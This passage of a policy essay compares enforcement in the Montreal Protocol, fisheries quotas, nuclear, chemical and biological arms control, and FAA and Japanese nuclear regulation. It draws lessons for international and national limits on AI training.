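In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, published in May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although governments were reporting almost no production. The difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested it was in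 eastern Asia. The researchers considered other explanations, such as changes in air circulation or faster leakage from old buildings, but concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

Campaigners found companies using CFC-11 before scientists had located the emissions precisely. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, an NGO, reported that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had admitted using the gas in foam. The companies said it was cheaper than the legal alternative and worked better. So although CFC-11 had supposedly been replaced at low cost, the remaining price difference was enough to lead small firms to use it once they thought nobody was checking.

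Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) that eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise in emissions of the gas. They used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which record spikes when the wind blows from polluted areas. By combining these measurements with weather models, they estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei. They could not say where the rest of the global rise came from, because too few stations cover other parts of the world.

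The Chinese government acted within months of the first paper. It inspected foam manufacturers, destroyed illegal production equipment and promised new laboratories and monitoring stations. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang fined a foam company and sentenced its manager to ten months in prison. But the illegal plants that officials reported finding were far too small to account for the emissions, so the public record still does not show who made most of the gas. The parties to the Protocol discussed the case at their annual meetings and asked the panels for more information, but they did not formally find China in breach.

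Emissions then fell quickly. In two papers published together in 2021, Montzka and colleagues estimated that global emissions dropped by about 26% between 2018 and 2019, to roughly the level of 2008–2012, and Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that annual emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes since 2014–2017. Park's team also found that emissions of related chemicals had declined one to two years earlier, which suggests that illegal production was already shrinking in 2017 or early 2018. Exposure may therefore have ended a trade that was already declining for other reasons, though the timing is uncertain. The end of the trade probably prevented any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

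Researchers published evidence of the rise in emissions about six years after it began, and emissions were back to normal only about a year later. The treaty's own monitoring missed the gas because it relies mainly on figures from governments, which leave out factories that a government doesn't know about or won't admit to. The Multilateral Fund had paid China $150 million to close its CFC plants, but inspectors had little reason to keep checking once the plants were closed. Researchers found the breach using stations that belonged to scientific networks, not to the treaty's enforcement system.

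### What separates the outcomes

| | European fishing quotas | US federal fisheries | CFCs under the Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of the scientists' figure | Advice that ministers may exceed | Ceiling that councils may not exceed | Advice that governments turn into binding limits |
| Governments that must agree | Many | Usually one | Almost all, though a majority can tighten a limit |
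| Cost of staying outside | Low; countries can set their own mackerel quotas | Fishers in federal waters cannot opt out | High, because of trade restrictions |
| Help with the cost of complying | Some public subsidies | Some public subsidies | The Fund pays developing countries' extra costs |
| Independent evidence of a breach | Surveys of fish, with large uncertainties | Surveys of fish, with large uncertainties | Measurements of the air |

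Governments eliminated CFCs without binding scientific advice, so such advice is not necessary for success. It seems most useful where each year's decision imposes visible losses on a small group, such as a fishing port, while the benefits come later and go to everyone. A minister who sets catch limits every December has a reason to add a little to the recommended catch. The parties to the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by fixing a schedule years in advance, so a government that wanted more CFCs would have had to reopen the schedule.

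A ceiling also cannot replace an agreement among governments. If the EU bound itself to ICES advice on mackerel, Norway and Iceland could catch what its boats left behind. A country that adopted a strict limit on AI training would have the same problem if developers abroad continued. Trade restrictions and payments addressed this problem for CFCs, but members of the agreement could refuse to buy CFCs without harming themselves much. It is much less clear whether they could refuse to trade with the leading AI countries without greater harm to themselves.

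In all three cases, governments made their biggest exceptions where people lacked a good alternative. Baltic flatfish crews could not avoid catching cod, strawberry growers could not easily replace methyl bromide, and the quotas of Spain and Portugal exceeded the advice most when the required cuts were deep. For AI, a good alternative would be a safer way for developers to get most of the benefits of a forbidden model. If none exists when a limit starts to constrain developers, they are likely to request exemptions quickly.

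It also matters whether scientists can measure what is being limited without the violator's permission. They can do this with fish and gases, which leave traces. Rigby's team, for example, used measurements from South Korean and Japanese islands to investigate Chinese emissions. Outsiders may notice the electricity and chips that a training run uses, but they cannot examine the model itself from a distance.

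## What has arms control shown about catching and punishing violations?

Nuclear inspectors have to enter the buildings where governments keep plutonium because they can't weigh it from a distance. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use nuclear and chemical weapons inspection as models for restricting AI training.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on their civilian nuclear material. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In the five nuclear-weapon states, safeguards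 cover only facilities that the governments volunteer.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

A government begins by declaring its nuclear facilities, their design and the material in each. The original rule normally required it to describe a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A later rule requires the first description as soon as the government decides to build the plant.

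Inspectors then audit the material much as accountants audit a warehouse:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should hold 550 kg. If inspectors find 547 kg, the missing 3 kg may have been stolen, but it may also be a measurement error or material stuck in the pipes. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes such stuck material as difficult to measure.

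The IAEA judges how much missing nuclear material matters by comparing it with a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
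| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The time limits roughly match how long a government would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these limits assume the government has already built the necessary workshops and tested the rest of the bomb. The quantities are less cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium and modern designers could manage with less.

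Accounting alone cannot always meet these goals. A large plant might extract 8,000 kg of plutonium from spent fuel each year. A measurement uncertainty of 1% would then be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore check the accounts at such plants more often and watch the material as it moves.

Seals and cameras monitor the material between inspectors' visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot keep them out. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras have run without a break, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The IAEA calls this *continuity of knowledge*. If inspectors lose it, they have to measure the material again.

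During a visit, inspectors rarely have time to test everything. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each with 1.6 kg of plutonium. A government that wants 8 kg empties five of them and refills them with something that weighs the same. If there are N containers, r of them are fakes and inspectors test n at random, the chance that they find at least one fake is

1 − C(N−r, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n containers from N, and C(N−r, n) is the number of choices that miss every fake. With 5 fakes among 100 containers and a sample of 20, the chance of missing them all is

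C(95, 20) / C(100, 20) = (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

The inspectors therefore have a 68% chance of catching the government. They would have to test 45 containers to raise that to 95%. They could instead come back each month and test a new sample of 20, which would give them a 97% chance by the third visit, but by then the government might have had time to build its bomb.

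A more careful government might take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 50 containers. A sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one of them, but inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to detect the missing tenth.

If inspectors find a discrepancy, the IAEA asks the government to explain it. The director general reports serious problems to the board of governors, where diplomats from 35 countries decide whether the state is in non-compliance. If it is, the IAEA's statute requires the board to report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force. Either step needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members (listed in Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026) are the five states that the NPT allows to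 have nuclear weapons.

### Iraq and the buildings nobody declared

The sampling formula works only for containers that inspectors know about. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and before the 1991 Gulf War inspectors visited its declared facilities about twice a year without finding a violation. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret weapons programme, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre the inspectors visited. They were enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and later abandoned.

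The IAEA could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but had never done so. There were also long gaps between routine inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, hoping to make a bomb before inspectors noticed. Coalition bombing interrupted the work.

Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme became known only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The Security Council then gave inspectors access to almost anywhere in the country. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as an IAEA team photographed trucks carrying away magnets used to enrich uranium. The IAEA's board found Iraq in non-compliance the next month. Monitoring before the war had failed largely because the rules governments adopted gave inspectors too little access.

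In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to fill this gap. Governments that accept it also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. But the protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 countries have brought it into force, Iran has not.

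Governments have also made the mistake of punishing a country for a violation that inspectors had not found. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, justifying the invasion partly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They found no stockpiles. Better inspection cannot prevent a wrongful penalty if the governments imposing it disregard the inspectors' findings.

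### North Korea and a breach that inspectors caught

The IAEA did much better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples and checked the date by measuring radioactive decay. About 4.7% of the isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 in the first year after purification, and 13.5% in the first three, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was purified. The samples indicated several operations between 1989 and 1991, so North Korea might have hidden some plutonium.

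In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. This was less than a year after the first inspection, and no later evidence has shown that the inspectors or the board were wrong.

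The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. China, North Korea's neighbour and ally, opposed them. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korea had enough artillery near the border to kill many people in Seoul.

Instead, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held under IAEA monitoring for eight years, so diplomacy had some effect even without UN sanctions. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of having a separate uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, and North Korea carried out five more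 tests by 2017.

The breach went unpunished for more than 13 years after the board's finding. Russia later weakened the sanctions on North Korea. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, ending 14 years of its work. Britain has accused Russia of receiving North Korean ballistic missiles for its war in Ukraine. If that is correct, a permanent member of the Security Council ended the monitoring of sanctions it was breaking.

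### Iran and the return of sanctions

The 2015 agreement with Iran was supposed to prevent a veto in the UN Security Council from protecting a violator. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67% cap on uranium enrichment, and the UN lifted sanctions. If a participant complained of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes this procedure, known as snapback.

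Snapback reversed the effect of a veto. Russia could normally veto a resolution imposing sanctions, but under snapback a resolution was needed to keep sanctions off, and France or Britain could veto it.

The United States abandoned the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began exceeding those limits the following year. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had been following without having ratified.

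By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 (0.6 × 440.9), or 10.6 significant quantities. Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the roughly 90% typically used in weapons, but most of the enrichment work was already done.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain during years of investigation. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. In early July Iran's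 president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

In August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback. Russia and China tried to prolong the sanctions relief but lost the last vote, on 26 September, by nine to four with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The UN secretariat says the sanctions returned the next day. Russia and China deny this, arguing among other things that the Western powers broke the agreement first and that the UN's restrictions expired permanently in October 2025.

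A year later, the committee responsible for overseeing the sanctions had not met once, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It had no chair, and Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates for its expert panel. On 17 September 2026 the two countries, both permanent members of the Security Council, vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 of the 15 members supported. Snapback had legally restored the sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China help enforce them.

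The IAEA's board was also slow, waiting almost 15 months after its finding to report Iran to the Security Council, on 9 September 2026. The four Western governments behind the resolution said that the board had postponed this mandatory step to give Iran more chances to comply (UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would probably block any action. The Council did discuss the referral on 27 October, over the objections of Russia and China, which could not veto the meeting because the vote was procedural (Kayhan's *نشست شورای امنیت سازمان ملل در پی ارجاع پرونده ایران از آژانس* (2026)).

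Iran says the American and Israeli attacks caused the alleged non-compliance (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The attacks cannot have caused the breach that the IAEA's board identified in June 2025, because the board identified it the day before the bombing, but they do explain much of what followed. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and in November Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

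The Western governments reply that no technical or nuclear safety problem now prevents inspections, and that Iran may not suspend its safeguards obligations under any circumstances. The IAEA points out that the 2025 attacks spared 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities. Inspectors did some work in Iran before the attacks of February 2026, but since then Iran has let them only into the Bushehr power plant. Damage from the 2025 attacks cannot explain why Iran keeps inspectors out of the other sites those attacks spared. But a government that expects more air strikes has an obvious reason to hide where its uranium is, whether or not the law permits it.

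The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three main enrichment plants, so this penalty affected production more than anything the Security Council did. The uranium Iran had already enriched to 60% probably survived, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks. But by November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, they could not verify where the uranium was, and the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it.

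In Iran, monitoring worked well enough to reveal the breach, and the board's ruling was slow but clear. But the response failed. The UN was divided, and the bombing led to inspectors losing most of their access.

### When the nuclear powers inspect each other

No higher authority can punish the United States or Russia for violations, so they have relied on monitoring each other and threatening to stop complying. Their monitoring was sometimes very good. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. The paper adds that AI has no equivalent physical measurement that would reveal a harmful system in advance.

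New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each to inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the United States declared that Russia was not complying with the treaty. The following month President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though he promised to respect the limit on warheads.

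The United States retaliated by withholding data that New START required it to share. This response was proportionate, but it did not bring Russia back to the treaty, and it left each side less able to check whether the other was keeping to the limit. In its last annual reports on the treaty, the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit, but could not say for certain. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor, which ended the last binding limit on the world's two largest nuclear arsenals.

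The NPT has no expiry date. Its members normally review it every five years, but the treaty gives these review conferences no power to punish violators. The conferences traditionally adopt their final document by consensus. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia rejected a text that mentioned the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops had seized. The 2026 conference was due to run in New York from 27 April to 22 May, starting two months after the new attacks on Iran.

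### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons for all its members, including the five nuclear powers. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them while inspectors watched. Russia and the United States missed the 2012 deadline by years, but the United States finished destroying the last declared stocks in July 2023.

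Inspectors are well placed to verify destruction. They know how much material a government has declared, they can watch it enter the incinerator or reactor, and nobody can use it afterwards. As in Iraq, the difficulty is finding what a government has not declared.

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, which other countries helped remove and destroy within about two years. But OPCW experts kept finding gaps in its declaration. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible.

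Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of that investigation. In 2018 the convention's members voted to let the OPCW identify perpetrators, so that a veto could no longer block such findings. The OPCW's investigators attributed several more attacks to Syria, and in 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, a mild penalty for gassing civilians. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might be linked to his chemical weapons programme, far more than he had declared.

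The convention contains a stronger tool for finding undeclared weapons. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop one only if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. As with snapback, those who want to prevent action must find the votes.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection of another member. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its intelligence, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The accused can also delay full access for up to 108 hours and negotiate over what inspectors see. If they find nothing, the accuser looks reckless for having challenged a country that now seems innocent. Some supporters of the convention argue that members settle their suspicions privately and that the mere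 possibility of a challenge deters cheating. But it did not deter Syria, and it is unlikely to worry other violators much when governments have avoided the procedure for almost 30 years.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union, which helped to draft the convention, had a veto there. Around the time it signed, the Soviet Union was greatly expanding a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation, and they prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

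In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. Meselson could investigate there only about 13 years later, after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with colleagues, settled the question by showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory and that animals had died further along the same line.

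A defector described the wider programme to British intelligence in 1989. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet government in private, partly because they did not want to weaken its reformist leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, such as chambers for testing explosive devices. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Nobody imposed a penalty, and Russia soon stopped cooperating with visits.

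From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted routine visits and allowed investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose American biodefence research and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats.

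The first of these objections is hard to dismiss in biology. No quantity of anthrax is small enough to ignore, because someone can grow a large stock from a single vial. The same fermenter can make vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. A laboratory that develops defences may need to handle the same organisms that an attacker would use. Inspectors who found anthrax would often still have to judge what its owners intended.

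Supporters of the protocol argued that visits would make it riskier to run a large programme, even if inspectors missed some vials. The 1991 visits give this argument some support. The experts found strong grounds for suspicion in a few days, even though their hosts had prepared for them. A small programme might well have escaped detection, but Biopreparat would have had trouble hiding dozens of sites from regular visitors for almost two decades.

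China, Iran and some other countries also obstructed the protocol. They wanted it to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and Western governments refused to loosen them. American drug companies lobbied against routine visits. Since the negotiators worked by consensus, and the United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, its opposition was enough to end the talks. In December 2001 it proposed winding up the negotiating group. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead work on an AI system to verify the convention, though such a system would need data from laboratories that governments do not have to open.

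### From the finding to the penalty

The IAEA gives its inspectors a month to notice that plutonium is missing. The Security Council has no deadline for responding.

| State | Official finding of a breach | UN sanctions for it |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea (nuclear) | April 1993 | October 2006, after its first nuclear test |
| Iran (nuclear) | September 2005 | December 2006 |
| Syria (chemical) | August 2016 | None; Russia and China vetoed them in February 2017 |
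| Iran (nuclear) | June 2025 | September 2025, through snapback; Russia and China do not recognise them |

Better detection adds little when a violator expects no response, as the deterrence inequality implies. North Korea's 13 years would have been no shorter if inspectors had sampled twice as many containers. Better detection can still help when governments are genuinely unsure what happened, as they were after Sverdlovsk, or when a monitoring body can publish evidence that embarrasses a violator's protectors.

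Safeguards have a better record than these cases alone suggest. The IAEA's board has found only six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspectors deserve some credit, since a government is more likely to give up the bomb if it can check that its neighbours have done so too. But many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on American protection, so the selection effect that von Stein found in monetary treaties probably explains part of this record.

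The Council has also shown that it can act. Between 2006 and 2010, all five permanent members voted for four rounds of sanctions on Iran. These sanctions, and much harsher American and European ones, helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement, under which it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. China and Russia already had commercial ties with Iran, but they had fewer other disputes with the West than they did later. The Council's voting rules did not change between 2010, when it could enforce a limit, and 2026, when it could not.

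The 2015 agreement also depended on the governments that had imposed sanctions keeping their own commitments. The United States restored its sanctions in 2018, punishing Iran while inspectors were still confirming that it complied. That gave Iran less reason to keep to the limits and gave Russia and China their best argument for rejecting the UN sanctions in 2025.

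## Do national regulators stand up to the firms they oversee?

A national regulator can demand documents, enter a factory and stop sales, and companies cannot veto its decisions the way Russia and China can veto Security Council sanctions. But it may not want to use these powers if it has come to serve the industry it oversees. This is called regulatory capture, and it rarely requires bribery.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to get the regulation they want, because they care about it more than the public does. A strict rule may cost one manufacturer billions while making each passenger only slightly safer, so the manufacturer has much more reason to attend every hearing. It can also lobby the lawmakers who set the regulator's budget.

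Firms can also capture regulators in less visible ways. Regulators usually learn about a product from the people who make it, and may come to see its dangers as the makers do. Officials who hope to work for a firm later have a reason not to offend it, though a regulator that never hired from industry would have few people who had designed the products it oversees. Some governments tell a regulator to promote an industry as well as police it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had both duties until 1996, when Congress removed the duty to promote aviation after a crash in Florida killed 110 people.

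A regulator can make a bad decision without being captured if a firm misleads it. Checking whether the regulator's own experts knew about the danger helps distinguish deception from capture. If they knew and their managers overruled them, better information would not have helped.

### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed the FAA as a model for regulating AI. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic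 of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance, which would be another form of capture.

The FAA must certify the design of a new aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and rate how bad each failure would be. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, which usually requires backups. A milder rating allows more frequent failures and brings less scrutiny.

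The FAA has too few engineers to check all this, so it lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. Boeing paid the salaries of about 1,500 employees who were authorised to act for the FAA, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. Flying still became very safe under delegation, and US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But delegation gave the FAA little chance of noticing what Boeing's employees did not tell it.

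In the 2010s Boeing updated its 737 to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. The updated plane, the 737 MAX, had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

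*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test involving the plane's MCAS software. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

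In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign.

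On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

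The committee blamed regulatory capture, but much of its evidence about the design of MCAS points to concealment, because the FAA's experts lacked the facts they needed. The evidence for capture is stronger in two other decisions. FAA managers overruled their own specialists about lightning protection on Boeing's 787, and after the Lion Air crash the agency waited to ground the 737 MAX despite its own estimate of the danger. Its head of aviation safety at the time, Ali Bahrami, had left the FAA for an aerospace lobby group in 2013 and returned in 2017, though this does not prove that he favoured the industry.

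Surveys also suggest that the problem went beyond one aircraft. In 2016, 39% of the authorised representatives who answered a Boeing survey reported "undue pressure". In a later FAA survey, 43% of the employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can alter an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. Under the same law, the FAA must approve each authorised representative individually, and supervisors who put pressure on these representatives risk fines. Congress kept delegation, however, and soon relaxed the law's requirement that aircraft certified after December 2022 have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. It exempted the remaining versions of the 737 MAX in return for other safety improvements.

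### A cap that the FAA enforced

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a nearly new 737 MAX about 16,000 feet above Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft, and on 24 January it announced that Boeing could make no more than 38 737 MAX aircraft a month until it had improved its quality control.

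Boeing complied, but for more than a year the cap probably changed little. The company's own quality problems and a strike kept production below 38. It reached that rate only around mid-2025, and the FAA then held it there for several months. In October 2025, after inspectors reviewed Boeing's production lines, the agency raised the cap to 42. Boeing planned to ask for further increases in steps of five.

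The FAA's cap on 737 MAX production was easy to enforce because aircraft are large and cannot be delivered without a certificate that they are fit to fly. The FAA had taken back responsibility for issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, so it no longer relied on Boeing's employees to count the aircraft. The cap also didn't require grounding the thousands of aircraft that airlines were already flying. An AI regulator could count large training runs in a similar way, but judging whether a developer had improved its safety enough to deserve a higher cap would be much harder.

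### Japan before and after Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima nuclear accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the plant's operator. The regulators and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its electricity, but the regulators had not made TEPCO act. The regulators had also told operators not to worry about planning for a long blackout, then asked the operators to write the justification. The main problem was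 therefore not a lack of information.

In September 2012, the government replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's consent, and they serve fixed terms. The new law also restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. But most of the NRA's staff came from the old agency, and by 2022 former officials of the economy ministry held the top three posts in its secretariat.

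The NRA has refused a restart that the industry wanted. Its 2013 standards forbid reactor buildings above an active fault, and its expert panel twice concluded that there was one under the second reactor at Tsuruga, according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules*. The owner disagreed and applied to restart the reactor. The NRA rejected the application in November 2024, after a review of nearly nine years that included a two-year suspension over problems with the owner's documents. ABC News reported that it was the first rejection under the new standards, and it came while the government was trying to speed up restarts.

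The NRA has also enforced deadlines. Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai in March 2020 because it had not finished a backup control facility meant to withstand terrorist attacks. AP (2026) reported that only 13 of Japan's 57 commercial reactors were operating in January 2026, while 20 were offline and operators were dismantling the other 24. Strict regulation only partly explains why so few were operating, since courts and local governments have also blocked restarts.

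Politicians loosened the limit on how long reactors could run, which was normally 40 years, or 60 with the NRA's approval. In 2023 the Diet moved the rule into a law that the economy ministry administers and let operators exclude the years their reactors had spent offline from the total. The NRA's commissioners voted four to one to accept the change. The NRA still checks the safety of old reactors, but the ministry now decides how long they may run.

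### The data from Hamaoka

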